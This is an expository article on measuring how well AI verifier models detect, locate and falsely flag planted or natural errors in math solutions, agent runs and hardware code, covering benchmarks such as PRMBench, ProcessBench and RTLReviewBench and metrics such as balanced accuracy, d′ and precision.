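Getting a profile from documents with several errors requires matching each of the verifier's reports to an error. *When Does a Second Model Help?* plants five errors in each piece of work, one of each type. A report earns 3 points for naming a line that contains the error, up to 4 for sharing keywords with the error's description, and 1 for the right type. It counts as a match if it scores at least 2. A report that names the right line therefore counts even if its explanation is wrong, and a report that names no line can count if it uses enough of the right words. With one error per document,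 a benchmark can measure detection without such a rule.

The GPT-4 version in the table dates from November 2023. Newer models can work through a problem at length before they answer, and OpenAI's have progressed to the research manuscripts of October 2026. Claude Sonnet 4 caught every visible unrounded error in Panda's company accounts, though these mainly test arithmetic and odd decimals revealed some of the errors. The 68% is best read as a historical result. A profile applies to only one version of one model, so developers have to measure it again when the model changes.

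### One type can cover several wrong steps

Each flawed solution in PRMBench also contains one type of error, but Song and colleagues let the error spread over several steps. An average item has 13.4 steps, of which 2.1 are wrong. The average number of wrong steps varies by error type, from 1.6 for contradictions between steps to 2.8 for circular reasoning.

PRMBench has nine categories in three groups:

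- *Simplicity* covers redundant steps and circular reasoning.
- *Soundness* covers claims that contradict established facts, steps that contradict each other, rules borrowed from a domain where they don't apply, and false claims made with great confidence.
- *Sensitivity* covers missing conditions and subtly altered statements. It also includes 165 correct solutions that reach the answer by different routes, which act as controls.

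In one of Song and colleagues' examples, some of the steps labeled wrong are true but irrelevant to the problem. The problem asks for a product of four factors containing cosines. The solution correctly reduces this to a product of squared sines, but then brings in the formula for a *sum* of sines. The benchmark labels steps 8 to 15 as wrong. But the formula in step 9 is a true identity, and steps 10 and 11 apply it correctly. The first false equation is in step 12, where the solution drops a factor of one half from two angles. An early version of Gemini 2.0's reasoning model accepted the formula in step 9, and the benchmark counts this as a miss.

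The main metric, PRMScore, is based on verdicts on single steps. For wrong steps, precision is the share of flagged steps that are really wrong, and recall is the share of wrong steps that the verifier flags. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). A second F1 measures in the same way how well the verifier recognises correct steps. *MedPRMBench* (2026), a medical counterpart that uses the same metric, gives the formula as

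PRMScore = ½ × F1 for wrong steps + ½ × F1 for correct steps.

The Gemini model and OpenAI's o1-mini shared the best score of any model, 68.8 out of 100, though o1-mini was tested on a smaller sample. Three human volunteers scored 83.8. Gemini flagged 49.8% of wrong steps and accepted 89.0% of correct ones. With about 16% of steps wrong, these rates give an F1 of roughly 0.48 for wrong steps and 0.90 for correct ones, which average 0.69. A verifier can therefore score nearly 70 while missing half of the wrong steps.

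The best process reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, was close behind with 68.2. It scored higher than Gemini on confident false claims (78.6 versus 71.8) but much lower on redundant steps (50.4 versus 68.5). A redundant step is true, so a verifier trained to judge correctness has little basis for rejecting it.

Researchers still use PRMBench. *GPRM* (2026) describes it as a test of finding both the first wrong step and all the others. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that extra training raised a smaller Qwen verifier's overall score from 65.5 to 67.3. Its score on circular reasoning rose by 8.2 points, but its score on confident false claims fell by 3.5. On *MedPRMBench*, GPT-5.4 led the general-purpose models with 75.4, but that benchmark covers medical reasoning, so the score can't be compared with Gemini's 68.8.

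Some later comparisons exclude certain verifiers. Song and colleagues built PRMBench from solutions in PRM800K, a dataset whose step labels many process reward models were trained on. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) leaves those models out because they may have seen the original solutions.

### Checking the reasoning or checking the answer

Test makers can also design error types to find out what a verifier responds to. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo, 2026) uses this approach to audit a published metric, CoT-Pass@k. The standard metric, Pass@k, is the share of questions for which at least one of k attempts reaches the right answer. CoT-Pass@k counts an attempt only if a verifier also approves its chain of thought, the written reasoning. The extra check is worthwhile only if the verifier detects bad reasoning that leads to a right answer.

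The researchers took 720 solutions with correct answers, written by two Qwen3.5 models for competition and exam problems in English, Turkish and Portuguese. They made five versions of each using fixed text edits, without a language model. Three verifiers judged every version three times, and the researchers used the majority verdict. The metric's inventors also used one of these verifiers, R1-distill. The table shows how often each verifier accepted each version, with the shirt problem, where the correct change is $40, as an example.

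| Version | In the shirt problem | V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | R1-distill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 10 × 6 = 60, 100 − 60 = 40, answer $40 | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| One number changed mid-solution | 10 × 6 = **61**, answer $40 | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Last quarter of the reasoning deleted | No subtraction, answer $40 | 85% | 92% | 87% |
| Only the final answer changed | 100 − 60 = 40, answer **$41** | 18% | 34% | 71% |
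| Final answer changed throughout | 100 − 60 = **41**, answer **$41** | 25% | 54% | 62% |

Taşaltı and colleagues write that the design "gives each error type one job". The versions with a changed number or a deleted ending keep the right answer, so a verifier that rejects them more often than the originals must be responding to the reasoning. The last two versions have the same wrong answer, but the reasoning agrees with it only in the last one. If a verifier accepts the last version more often than the other, it is responding to the agreement between the reasoning and the answer.

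Each comparison uses versions of the same solution, so topic, difficulty and writing style can't explain the differences. Pairing also improves precision, because researchers can focus a statistical test on the solutions where the verdict changed. For V4-Flash and Qwen3.6, they could rule out a change of more than about 1.5 percentage points in either direction after a mid-solution number was edited. With two separate sets of 720 solutions, the margin for V4-Flash would have been about 2.6 points.

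Changing a number had no measurable effect on any of the verifiers. The researchers did not check by hand whether each changed number mattered, and some of the edits probably fell in side calculations, since the solutions were long, typically 12,000 to 24,000 tokens on the competition problems. But even if only one edit in five did real damage, a shift of at most 1.5 points means V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 caught no more than about 7.5% of the damaging edits.

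The verifiers differ on solutions with wrong answers. R1-distill accepted most of them. Qwen3.6's acceptance rate was 20 percentage points higher when the reasoning agreed with the wrong answer, even though those solutions contain more false statements. Taşaltı and colleagues conclude that such agreement dominates the verdicts of both Qwen3.6 and V4-Flash. This seems too strong for V4-Flash, whose acceptance rate rose by only 6.5 points and which still rejected three quarters of the solutions in which the reasoning and answer agreed. V4-Flash may have solved the problems itself, or detected that the substituted number didn't follow from the steps around it.

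With Qwen3.6 as the verifier, the average gap between Pass@64 and CoT-Pass@64 was 19.7 points for older models and 4.1 for newer ones. The smaller gap is weak evidence that newer models seldom reach right answers by bad reasoning, because in the audit the same verifier accepted 98% of solutions with a number changed in the middle. The audit used mid-sized open models as verifiers, and the strongest commercial models might do better.

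### Differences that remain within a type

Two solutions with the same type of error can still differ in where the error is, how long the solution is, how large the change is, and who made it. Each of these can affect the detection rate.

The error's **position** seems to matter only for some verifiers. Li and colleagues planted calculation errors in eight-step solutions, varying which step contained the error. On the GSM8K problems, GPT-4 flagged between 56% and 72% of them depending on the step, with no clear trend. In PRMBench, general-purpose models also performed steadily across positions, but process reward models such as Math-Shepherd-7B did better when the error came later.

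This makes the PRMBench profiles harder to interpret, because its error types occur at different positions. Circular reasoning begins at step 4.9 on average, and confident false claims at step 11.4. A process reward model that does better on confident false claims may be better at catching late errors in general.

**Length** has a larger effect when it varies widely. In *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025) sampled short, medium and long mathematical proofs from the NaturalProofs collection. They picked one line of each proof at random and had it minimally altered, for instance from "closed interval" to "open interval" or from n = m to n > m. Models then had to say whether the proof was correct and, if not, which line was wrong. The models' accuracy dropped sharply as proofs got longer.

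The models also did worse on longer unaltered proofs, where the expected answer was "no error", so missed errors can't be the whole explanation. The models may have raised more false alarms on long proofs, or found real flaws in them, since the researchers describe the collection as noisy. Longer proofs are probably also harder for reasons other than length.

Accuracy can fall in this way even if a verifier has the same error rates on every line. Suppose it reads forward, rejects 90% of wrong lines and 2% of correct ones, and stops at the first line it rejects.

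| Length of proof | Names the wrong line, halfway through | Passes a correct proof |
|---|---|---|
| 10 lines | 0.98⁴ × 0.9 = 83% | 0.98¹⁰ = 82% |
| 100 lines | 0.98⁴⁹ × 0.9 = 33% | 0.98¹⁰⁰ = 13% |

Li and colleagues found no clear effect of solution length on calculation errors, but their solutions had only two to nine steps. If one type of error occurs mainly in long solutions, its detection rate will reflect length as well as type.

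**Error size** mattered in only one part of the CoT-Pass@k audit. When a wrong answer ran throughout the solution, Qwen3.6 accepted 71% of answers within 1% of the correct value, but only 26% of those more than double it. All three verifiers missed a changed number in the middle of a solution, however large the change was.

**The editor**, the model that writes the errors, can affect detection rates as much as the error type does. Li and colleagues repeated part of their work with GLM-4 instead of GPT-4 writing the errors. GPT-4's detection rate for calculation errors rose from 68% to 82%, while its rate for missing steps hardly changed (94% and 95%). GLM-4 also caught more of its own calculation errors (61%) than of GPT-4's (47%). GLM-4's calculation errors were apparently more obvious, even though the rule was the same.

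A similar difference appears in *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark of made-up citations. Three models caught 66% to 73% of the fakes that a language model had written, but at least 92% of those designed to fool verifiers, so an edit called "adversarial" is evidently not necessarily hard to catch.

The verifier's instructions also affect detection rates. Li and colleagues asked models to find the wrong step and told them to assume a single type of error in a single step. In some runs they also named the type, which someone checking real work wouldn't know. Naming it raised GPT-3.5's localisation rate on GSM8K from 14.7% to 29.4% and GPT-4's from 84.3% to 87.8%.

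Benchmark makers can control such differences by varying them on purpose. Panda's benchmark combines each type of error with each of six sizes, so that researchers can compare type and size separately. But every added factor divides the items into smaller groups, which makes each group's detection rate less certain.

### Types overlap

Four of the nine error types in EIC-Math (counting errors, context value errors, unit conversion errors and contradictory steps) all put one wrong number into an otherwise sound expression. If a solution to the shirt problem contains 10 × 5 = 50, the solver may have miscounted the shirts or misread the question, and the text doesn't show which.

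Missing steps are even harder to tell apart from other error types. In one example, Tony takes 2 hours to walk to a shop and 24 minutes to run there on each of two other days. The flawed solution leaves out the step that converts 2 hours to 120 minutes and adds 2 + 24 + 24. Li and colleagues call this a missing step, but a reader could reasonably call it a unit conversion error.

Models often misnamed the error types. On the GSM8K problems, GPT-4 flagged 97% of the solutions with a missing step but gave the intended name in only 1%. Over all nine types, it chose the right name 52% of the time. GPT-3.5 often chose "calculation error" instead of the right name. Of the 392 operator errors it classified, it labeled 145 "calculation error" and 31 "operator error". The order of the types in the instructions also affected the results. People have similar difficulty, as in the physics pilot, where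 most labels fell into two categories.

Benchmark makers know which type of error they planted in each solution, so the verifier doesn't have to name the type for them to build its profile. The profile still depends on how they defined the types. If they count mixed units as missing steps, a low rate for missing steps could mean that a verifier overlooks gaps in an argument, or only that it overlooks mixed units. Rates from two benchmarks may therefore not be comparable even if their types have the same name.

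### How precise a profile is

Suppose a verifier catches 70 of 100 errors of one type. The 95% Wilson confidence interval for its detection rate runs from about 60% to 78%. If it catches 80 of 100 errors of another type, the 10-point difference has a margin of error of about 12 points either way, so the two types may be equally hard for it to catch. Narrowing the margin on a 70% rate to 5 points either way would take about 320 items of that type.

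Dividing the 100 items among six sizes leaves about 17 for each. If the verifier catches 12 of 17, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate is roughly 47% to 87%.

Nine error types form 36 pairs, so even if all nine were equally hard, about two pairs would be expected to differ at the usual 5% significance level by chance. GPT-4's weakness on calculation errors is too large to be explained this way, but the small differences among its other eight rates may be due to chance.

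### From a profile to a rate on real errors

Benchmark makers usually include about the same number of items of each error type, which makes the detection rates for each type equally precise. They often report the average of these rates, which would match the detection rate on real errors only if all the types were equally common or equally easy to catch.

If w is the share of real errors that belong to a type, and d is the verifier's detection rate for that type, then

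detection rate on real errors = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₉d₉.

GPT-4's average detection rate over the nine error types in EIC-Math, weighted equally, is 93.7%. Its rate is 68.1% on calculation errors and averages 96.9% over the other eight types. If half of real errors were calculation errors and the rest were spread evenly, its overall rate would be 0.5 × 68.1 + 0.5 × 96.9, or 82.5%. If only 2% were calculation errors, it would be 96.3%.

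Different weights can also change which verifier looks better, as in this invented example with two types.

| | Calculation errors | Missing steps | Equal mix | 80% calculation errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier A | 95% | 55% | 75% | 87% |
| Verifier B | 75% | 80% | 77.5% | 76% |

Verifier B has the higher average, but a developer whose model mostly makes calculation errors should choose verifier A. The developer can't reweight PRMScores in this way without the underlying counts, because F1 depends on the mix of correct and wrong steps.

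Finding the weights requires sorting a representative sample of real errors into types, which is difficult because the types overlap. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) covers natural errors in translating mathematical problems into Lean. Models found mismatched definitions much more reliably than translations that failed to preserve the intended meaning. But the examples came from places where users had already reported errors, so the paper does not use them to estimate how common each type is.

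Some real errors will also fit none of the types. If their share were about 17%, as Just and colleagues found for software faults, and a verifier caught 80% of the errors that did fit, its overall detection rate could be from 66% to 83%, depending on how many of the other errors it caught.

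## Detection, localisation and false alarms

A verifier's profile covers only how it handles flawed solutions, so a program that flagged everything would score 100% on every type of error. Some real verifiers come close. When Yeadon and colleagues gave eight models physics solutions to check without the correct answers, DeepSeek V4 Flash flagged 97.2% of the flawed solutions, more than any other model, but also 92.2% of the correct ones.

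### Combining the two rates

Researchers often call the detection rate *sensitivity*, a term from medical testing. *Specificity* is the share of correct solutions that the verifier accepts, or 1 minus the false-alarm rate. The average of the two is

balanced accuracy = (sensitivity + specificity) / 2.

For ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues combine the results differently. A verifier succeeds on a flawed solution only if it names the first wrong step. If a is the share of flawed solutions on which it does so, and b is the share of correct solutions it accepts, then

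ProcessBench score = 2 × a × b / (a + b).

This is the harmonic mean of a and b. Zheng and colleagues call it an F1 score, but it isn't the F1 used in PRMBench.

Suppose a verifier checks 100 flawed and 100 correct solutions. It flags 90 of the flawed solutions and correctly locates the error in 60 of those. It also flags 20 of the correct solutions.

| Measure | This verifier | Flags everything | Passes everything |
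|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| Specificity | 80% | 0% | 100% |
| Balanced accuracy | 85% | 50% | 50% |
| ProcessBench score | 68.6% | 0% | 0% |

A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two numbers, so a verifier can't make up for failing on one group of solutions by doing well on the other. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a 2024 model, accepted every correct grade-school solution in ProcessBench but located the error in only 15.5% of the flawed ones. The ordinary average of those two rates is 57.8%, but the model's ProcessBench score, which is their harmonic mean, was 26.8%.

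Another option is to subtract the false-alarm rate from the detection rate, which gives 90 − 20 = 70 points for the verifier above. This difference equals 2 × balanced accuracy − 100, the score *VerifierBench* (2026) uses to test verifier programs written by language models. A verifier that always gives the same verdict scores 0, and a perfect one scores 100. In *VerifierBench*, a program that crashes or gives no verdict gets no credit for that item.

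A verifier can achieve high balanced accuracy without checking the reasoning. Yeadon and colleagues calculated the score for a rule that flags a solution whenever its final answer disagrees with the answer key. The rule catches 83 of the 107 flawed solutions and raises no false alarms, for a balanced accuracy of 88.8%. Without the key, the best of the eight models, Fable 5, reached 84.4%. However, the rule can't locate an error because it uses only the final answer.

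### What "exactly one error" gives away

In the shirt problem, step 2 contains the error 10 × 6 = 50. A verifier might estimate the chance of an error at 2% for step 1, 30% for step 2 and 10% for step 3. If it flags only steps with an estimate above 50%, it will accept the solution. If we tell it that exactly one step is wrong, it can choose step 2, which has the highest estimate, and be correct. Its localisation rate on this item rises from 0% to 100%, even though its estimates for the individual steps are the same in both cases.

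When a verifier is told that exactly one step is wrong and must pick it, psychologists call the task a *forced choice*. It tests whether the verifier ranks the wrong step as the most suspicious, and it needs no threshold for how suspicious a step must be. The verifier can also find the error by elimination: if it can confirm ten of eleven steps, it can name the remaining one without understanding what is wrong with it.

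Someone who picks one of n steps at random will be right 1/n of the time, or 33% for three steps and 9% for eleven. To compare solutions of different lengths, we can rescale the localisation rate L so that chance scores 0:

corrected rate = (L − chance) / (1 − chance).

Correcting for chance reduces a forced-choice rate of 60% to 40% for solutions with three steps and to 56% for those with eleven. Yeadon and colleagues make the same correction, although their verifiers could also pass a solution, which lowers the chance level. The correction reduces their average localisation rate without the answer key from 26.1% to 19.9%.

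The 1/n level assumes that only the error itself sets the wrong step apart. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) shows how badly this assumption can fail. It covers 311 runs by an AI agent, each with 30 steps and one injected error. The paper trained a simple text classifier to score each step separately by its words, then picked the highest-scoring step. On tasks held out of training, this method found the error in all 311 runs, whereas chance would give about 3%. The words that mattered most included "already", "so" and "now", so the classifier was relying on style. Picking the highest-scoring step also required no rule for deciding whether a run contained an error at all.

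The EIC-Math prompt for finding the wrong step also set a forced choice, whereas under the ProcessBench prompt the verifier gives the number of the first wrong paragraph, or −1 if it finds no error. The −1 option means that the verifier needs a threshold for reporting an error, and it lets researchers measure false alarms on correct solutions. Running both prompts on the same flawed solutions would help show why a verifier misses errors. A verifier that does well only on the forced choice ranks the steps correctly but sets its threshold too high, while one that fails on both can't pick out the error.

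### Noticing an error and naming its step

Mittal and Arike (2026), in *C²-Faith*, tested detection and localisation on planted errors. They took 450 solutions from PRM800K in which people had marked every step as correct and useful. They had a language model rewrite one step in each so that it no longer followed from the earlier ones, leaving the later steps unchanged. In the first task, a verifier saw the solution up to the target step and judged only that step. In the second, it read the whole solution and named the first bad step, or answered −1 if it found none. They also ran both tasks on the unaltered solutions to measure false alarms.

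| Verifier | Flags altered step | Flags correct step | Flags flawed solution | Names right step | Flags correct solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 89.3% | 57.6% | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 88.4% | 55.8% | 49.3% |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 94.2% | 68.0% | 40.4% |

These 2025 models flagged about nine in ten flawed solutions but named the right step in only 56% to 68%. Their localisation rates were still far above chance. The errors were always between 30% and 90% of the way through a solution, so a typical 13-step solution had eight possible error locations, and a random guess among them would be right 12.5% of the time.

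GPT-4.1 objected to 54.9% of the correct solutions, so some of its detections were probably false alarms on solutions that happened to be flawed. Suppose it raises groundless objections to flawed solutions at the same rate, whether or not it finds the planted error. It then passes a flawed solution with probability (1 − 0.549) × (1 − d), where d is the share of planted errors it finds. It passed 10.7% of the flawed solutions, so d is about 76%, well below its detection rate of 89.3%.

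False alarms also affect how models rank. GPT-4.1 scored slightly higher than DeepSeek-V3.1 on both detection and localisation over whole solutions. But it scored lower under the ProcessBench formula, at 50.6% against 53.1%, because DeepSeek-V3.1 accepted more of the correct solutions.

When the verifiers flagged a flawed solution, the step they named was on average 0.4 to 1.2 steps too early. Mittal and Arike suggest that the verifiers stopped at the first suspicious step. If they had instead objected to the step after the altered one, which may contradict it, their guesses would have been too late.

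The false-alarm rates may be partly due to the prompts. The published versions have no visible placeholder for the original problem, so the verifiers may have rejected steps that relied on facts from it.

### False alarms add up over the steps

As in the earlier example of long proofs, suppose a verifier wrongly rejects each correct step at a fixed rate f, independently of the others. The chance of at least one false alarm over m correct steps is

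1 − (1 − f)^m.

If a verifier wrongly rejects each correct step with a probability of 5%, independently of the others, the chance that it rejects at least one of 11 correct steps is 1 − 0.95^11, or 43%. To keep the false-alarm rate for the whole solution at 5%, it could wrongly reject only about 0.5% of correct steps.

Real verifiers can raise fewer false alarms than this formula predicts. In C²-Faith, o4-mini rejected 10.4% of correct steps when it judged them one at a time. The formula would then predict false alarms on 76% of 13-step solutions, but o4-mini flagged 40.4% of solutions when it judged them whole. It may judge a solution differently when it reads all of it at once, and its false alarms may also cluster in a few solutions.

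Yeadon and colleagues also had their models judge one step at a time, with the later steps hidden, and flagged a solution if the model rejected any step. Average balanced accuracy fell from 63.7% to 61.4%, and the localisation rate fell from 26.1% to 19.6%. Fable 5 still accepted 96.7% of the correct solutions, which would mean wrongly rejecting only about 0.3% of steps if each solution had ten. False alarms therefore need not build up to a high rate if the verifier is accurate enough on each step. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of accumulated false alarms on the averages, because hiding the later steps also removed information.

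False alarms also distort results on flawed solutions. Suppose a 12-step solution has its error in the last step. A verifier reads forward, wrongly rejects 5% of correct steps, stops at the first step it rejects, and catches 60% of errors that it reaches. It gets through the first 11 steps without a false alarm 57% of the time, so

detection rate = 1 − 0.57 × 0.40 = 77%,

localisation rate = 0.57 × 0.60 = 34%.

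Without false alarms, both rates would be 60%. The same mistakes make the verifier look better at detection and worse at localisation.

### Stricter or better

A verifier can raise its detection rate simply by objecting more readily. Signal-detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people notice faint signals, separates this from a real improvement. It uses

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

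where z converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve. A higher d′ means that the verifier distinguishes flawed from correct solutions better. The verifier that flags 90% of flawed solutions and 20% of correct ones has a d′ of about 2.12. If its suspicion follows bell curves of equal width for the two groups, changing only its threshold gives these results:

| Threshold | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Balanced accuracy |
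|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 68% | 5% | 82% |
| Original | 90% | 20% | 85% |
| Strict | 97% | 40% | 78% |

Detection rates alone make the strict version look much better because they don't count false alarms. Balanced accuracy does count them, but it also changes with the threshold, so a difference of a few points doesn't prove that one verifier distinguishes the groups better than another.

In *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) changed a model's strictness by altering its hidden states, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text. They took the states at the paragraph break just before the model discusses a step, averaged them over cases where it went on to reject a wrong step, and subtracted the average over cases where it accepted one. Adding the difference to the model's hidden states while it checked new solutions made it stricter.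 A second set of numbers, built from correct solutions, made it more lenient.

On ProcessBench's competition problems, Qwen3-8B accepted 33.3% fewer flawed solutions under the best strict setting and rejected 56.5% fewer correct ones under the best lenient setting. But applying either setting to every solution raised accuracy on one group and lowered it on the other. Zhou and colleagues then trained a small model to predict whether each solution was correct, and used the prediction to decide whether to make the verifier stricter or more lenient. On Hard2Verify, this raised another verifier's accuracy from 28.5% to 37.3% on flawed solutions and from 76.2% to 81.0% on correct ones, which a change in overall strictness alone could not have done.

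The same experiments show that the choice of summary score matters. Prompting Qwen3-8B to be more critical raised its accuracy on flawed Hard2Verify solutions from 12.8% to 18.0% but lowered it on correct ones from 94.0% to 78.6%. The harmonic mean rose from 22.4% to 29.1%, while the ordinary average fell from 53.4% to 48.3%. Whether the new prompt was an improvement depends on how harmful missed errors are compared with false alarms, which neither average measures.

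Earlier conversation can also change a model's strictness unintentionally. Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, gave three open models ProcessBench solutions to check. When a model had already checked and repaired a different solution in the same conversation, its false-alarm rate was 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points lower than after an unrelated conversation of similar length, depending on the model and the wording of the task. Detection also fell slightly. The researchers found no reliable change in d′, although their test was not sensitive enough to detect a small one. A benchmark containing only flawed solutions would have shown the slight fall in detection but not the larger fall in false alarms.

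They also read 50 false alarms from one of the models, Ministral-3-14B, to check whether any pointed to real mistakes that the annotators had missed. They judged 41 to be wrong and eight to be defensible under a stricter standard. The remaining one probably reflected a mistake in the benchmark's label. In one case, the model rejected a step but described its calculation as correct.

### When few solutions are flawed

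Benchmarks often contain similar numbers of flawed and correct solutions, but in practice flawed ones may be much rarer. At the same detection and false-alarm rates, this would lower a verifier's *precision*, the share of flagged solutions that are flawed. The table applies a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 20% to 1,000 solutions.

| | Half are flawed | One in ten is flawed |
|---|---|---|
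| Flawed solutions flagged | 450 of 500 | 90 of 100 |
| Correct solutions flagged | 100 of 500 | 180 of 900 |
| Precision | 450/550 = 82% | 90/270 = 33% |

The verifier is equally good in both columns. But when one solution in ten is flawed, two thirds of its objections are wrong.

A model that detects nearly every injected error can still raise many false alarms. *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation* (Bąba and Chudziak, 2026) used graphs that people had drawn of the arguments in 112 short texts, with links showing which statements support or attack others. The study injected one structural defect at a time, such as a missing field or a circle of statements supporting one another, and had Gemini 3.7 Flash review each graph three times. The model flagged between 96% and 100% of the defects of each kind at least once, but it also objected to 11 of the 112 correct graphs (9.8%).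 At these rates, if one graph in ten had a defect, nearly half of the model's objections would be to correct graphs.

When a model reviews the same solution several times, its detection rate depends on how many reviews must flag the error. Gemini flagged 96% of missing fields in at least one of the three reviews and 93% in all three. Its verdict changed between identical requests on 6.2% of the correct graphs, so its false-alarm rate also depends on this rule. A detection rate based on several attempts should therefore use the same rule as the false-alarm rate beside it.

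The false-alarm rate also depends on which objections count. Gemini made 261 objections to the correct graphs, but 218 concerned labels that the researchers had assigned mechanically because the original annotations had none. Most of these 218 objections were right, so Bąba and Chudziak counted only objections to the parts that people had annotated.

*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) measured both rates for six open models. Ghafouri started with 193 correct runs by AI agents that looked up patients' results and ordered drugs or tests in a simulated hospital record system. Ghafouri then made 416 copies with one error each, such as a dose ten times too high or a skipped laboratory check. The table gives results for verifiers that saw the full record of each run. We can calculate the last column from the other two.

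| Verifier | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Precision if one run in ten is faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss 120B | 96% | 14% | 43% |
| Qwen3 32B | 89% | 5% | 66% |
| Qwen3 8B | 87% | 13% | 43% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 3% | 76% |
| MedGemma 27B | 78% | 3% | 74% |
| gpt-oss 20B | 71% | 1% | 89% |

The verifier with the highest detection rate, gpt-oss 120B, has one of the two lowest precisions, and the verifier with the lowest detection rate has the highest precision. A hospital might still prefer gpt-oss 120B if a missed error could kill someone and checking a false alarm takes a minute.

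Ghafouri calculates that only 25% of the strongest verifier's warnings would be right if 1% of runs were faulty, and 63% if 5% were. These estimates are uncertain because the false-alarm rate of about 3% is based on roughly five false alarms in 193 correct runs, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 6%. With a detection rate of 85% and 1% of runs faulty, the share of warnings that are right could be from about 13% to 44%. Adding more correct runs would narrow this range, but adding more flawed ones would hardly change it.

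In another condition, the verifiers saw only the task and the agent's final answer. They flagged 56% of the correct runs and 89% of the errors that Ghafouri had rated most dangerous, although none of those errors changed the final answer, so the verifiers had no way to see them. With the full record and the same instructions, they flagged 92% of those errors and only 8% of the correct runs. Almost all the benefit of seeing the full record was therefore a drop in false alarms, which the detection rate doesn't measure.

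Ghafouri guards against this by comparing each faulty run with the correct run it came from. If the verifier flags only the faulty version in b₁₀ of n pairs, and only the correct version in b₀₁, then

paired discrimination = (b₁₀ − b₀₁) / n.

A verifier gets no credit for flagging something that was already in the original, because flags on both versions cancel out. Ghafouri also made 60 harmless edits, such as reordering fields or adding a zero after a decimal. These made little difference to the verdicts, so the verifiers were probably not just reacting to signs of editing.

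### Figures to report with a detection rate

Suppose the 100 correct solutions are the originals of the 100 flawed ones, and each has 11 steps. A benchmark could then report the following results for the verifier introduced at the start of this section. The figures not already given are invented.

| Figure | Result |
|---|---|
| Flawed solutions flagged | 90 of 100 |
| Correct originals flagged | 20 of 100 (95% confidence interval 13% to 29%) |
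| Pairs with only the flawed version flagged | 71 |
| Pairs with only the original flagged | 1 |
| Right step named | 60 of 100 |
| Right step expected if flagged solutions got a random step | 8 of 100 |
| Harmlessly edited solutions flagged | 21 of 100 |
| Solutions with no usable verdict | 0 of 200 |
| Verdicts that changed on a repeat run | 12 of 200 |

The makers should also publish the prompt, including any statement that there is exactly one error and any option to answer "no error". For a process reward model, they should give the cutoff and explain how they chose it. If they picked the one that maximises the score on the same test items, the result will be too favourable. Developers can then use the first two rates, with their own estimate of what share of solutions are flawed, to work out what share of the verifier's objections would be right.

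## Whether injected errors stand in for the errors models make

Benchmark makers plant an error by changing one line of a correct solution, so the rest of the text still reflects the right answer. When a solver makes a mistake, they also write down the reasoning behind it, which can make the mistake look right.

In the shirt problem, a benchmark maker can plant 10 × 6 = 50, which anyone who checks the multiplication will catch. A solver might instead misread the half-price offer as covering only every second shirt. Three shirts would then cost $20 each and three would cost $10 each, so the total would be $90 and the change from $100 would be $10. The arithmetic is correct and each claim follows from the one before, so a verifier has to go back to the question to find the mistake. A benchmark maker could plant this error too, but an instruction to change one small thing is unlikely to produce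 it.

Many current models detect and correct mistakes as they work, so the natural errors left in a finished solution are ones the solver missed. A verifier with similar training may miss them too. But natural errors aren't always harder to catch than injected ones, because a weak solver can make obvious mistakes.

### Real and planted bugs in the same hardware designs

The cleanest comparison comes from hardware. Engineers describe digital circuits in register-transfer level (RTL) code, which specifies how a chip's stored values change with each clock tick. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) had twelve models review modules written in Verilog, a common language for RTL code. Given a specification and one module, a model had to judge, without running the code, whether the module was correct or buggy.

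The main set has 114 designs, each with a correct module and a buggy one. In 97 of them, the bug is a natural error in code that a language model wrote and that compiled but failed its tests. People planted the other 17 bugs by hand. Zhu and Ranawat (2026), in *What Do RTL Repair Benchmarks Actually Measure?*, collected the natural errors because they worried that planted bugs would reflect how their makers built them.

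For 42 of the designs, Mahmud also had a mutant, which is a copy of the correct module with one small change. The real bug and the mutant for each design therefore share a specification and a correct version. The table shows how each model did on these 42 designs.

| Model | Real bugs missed | Mutants missed | Correct modules rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 9 | 4 | 13 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3 | 1 | 12 |
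| o4-mini | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 2 | 1 | 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2 | 0 | 16 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1 | 1 | 18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (thinking) | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| All twelve | 28 of 504 | 9 of 504 | 111 of 504 |

The models missed 5.6% of the real bugs and 1.8% of the mutants. They rejected 22% of the correct modules in the run with real bugs and 21% in the run with mutants. The correct modules were the same in both runs, so the difference in rejection rates is just variation between runs.

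The six models that rejected at most six correct modules still showed the gap, missing 9 of 252 real bugs and 2 of 252 mutants. The gap therefore isn't explained by models that reject most modules, which will miss few bugs of either kind.

The detection rates are 94.4% for real bugs and 98.2% for mutants, so testing only on mutants would overstate detection by about four percentage points and understate the number of missed bugs by a factor of three. The second error matters more to a team deciding whether to skip a slower check. The modules were short, at 6 to 134 lines, and most of the designs came from a public benchmark whose answers may have been in the models' training data. The gap could be larger on unfamiliar code.

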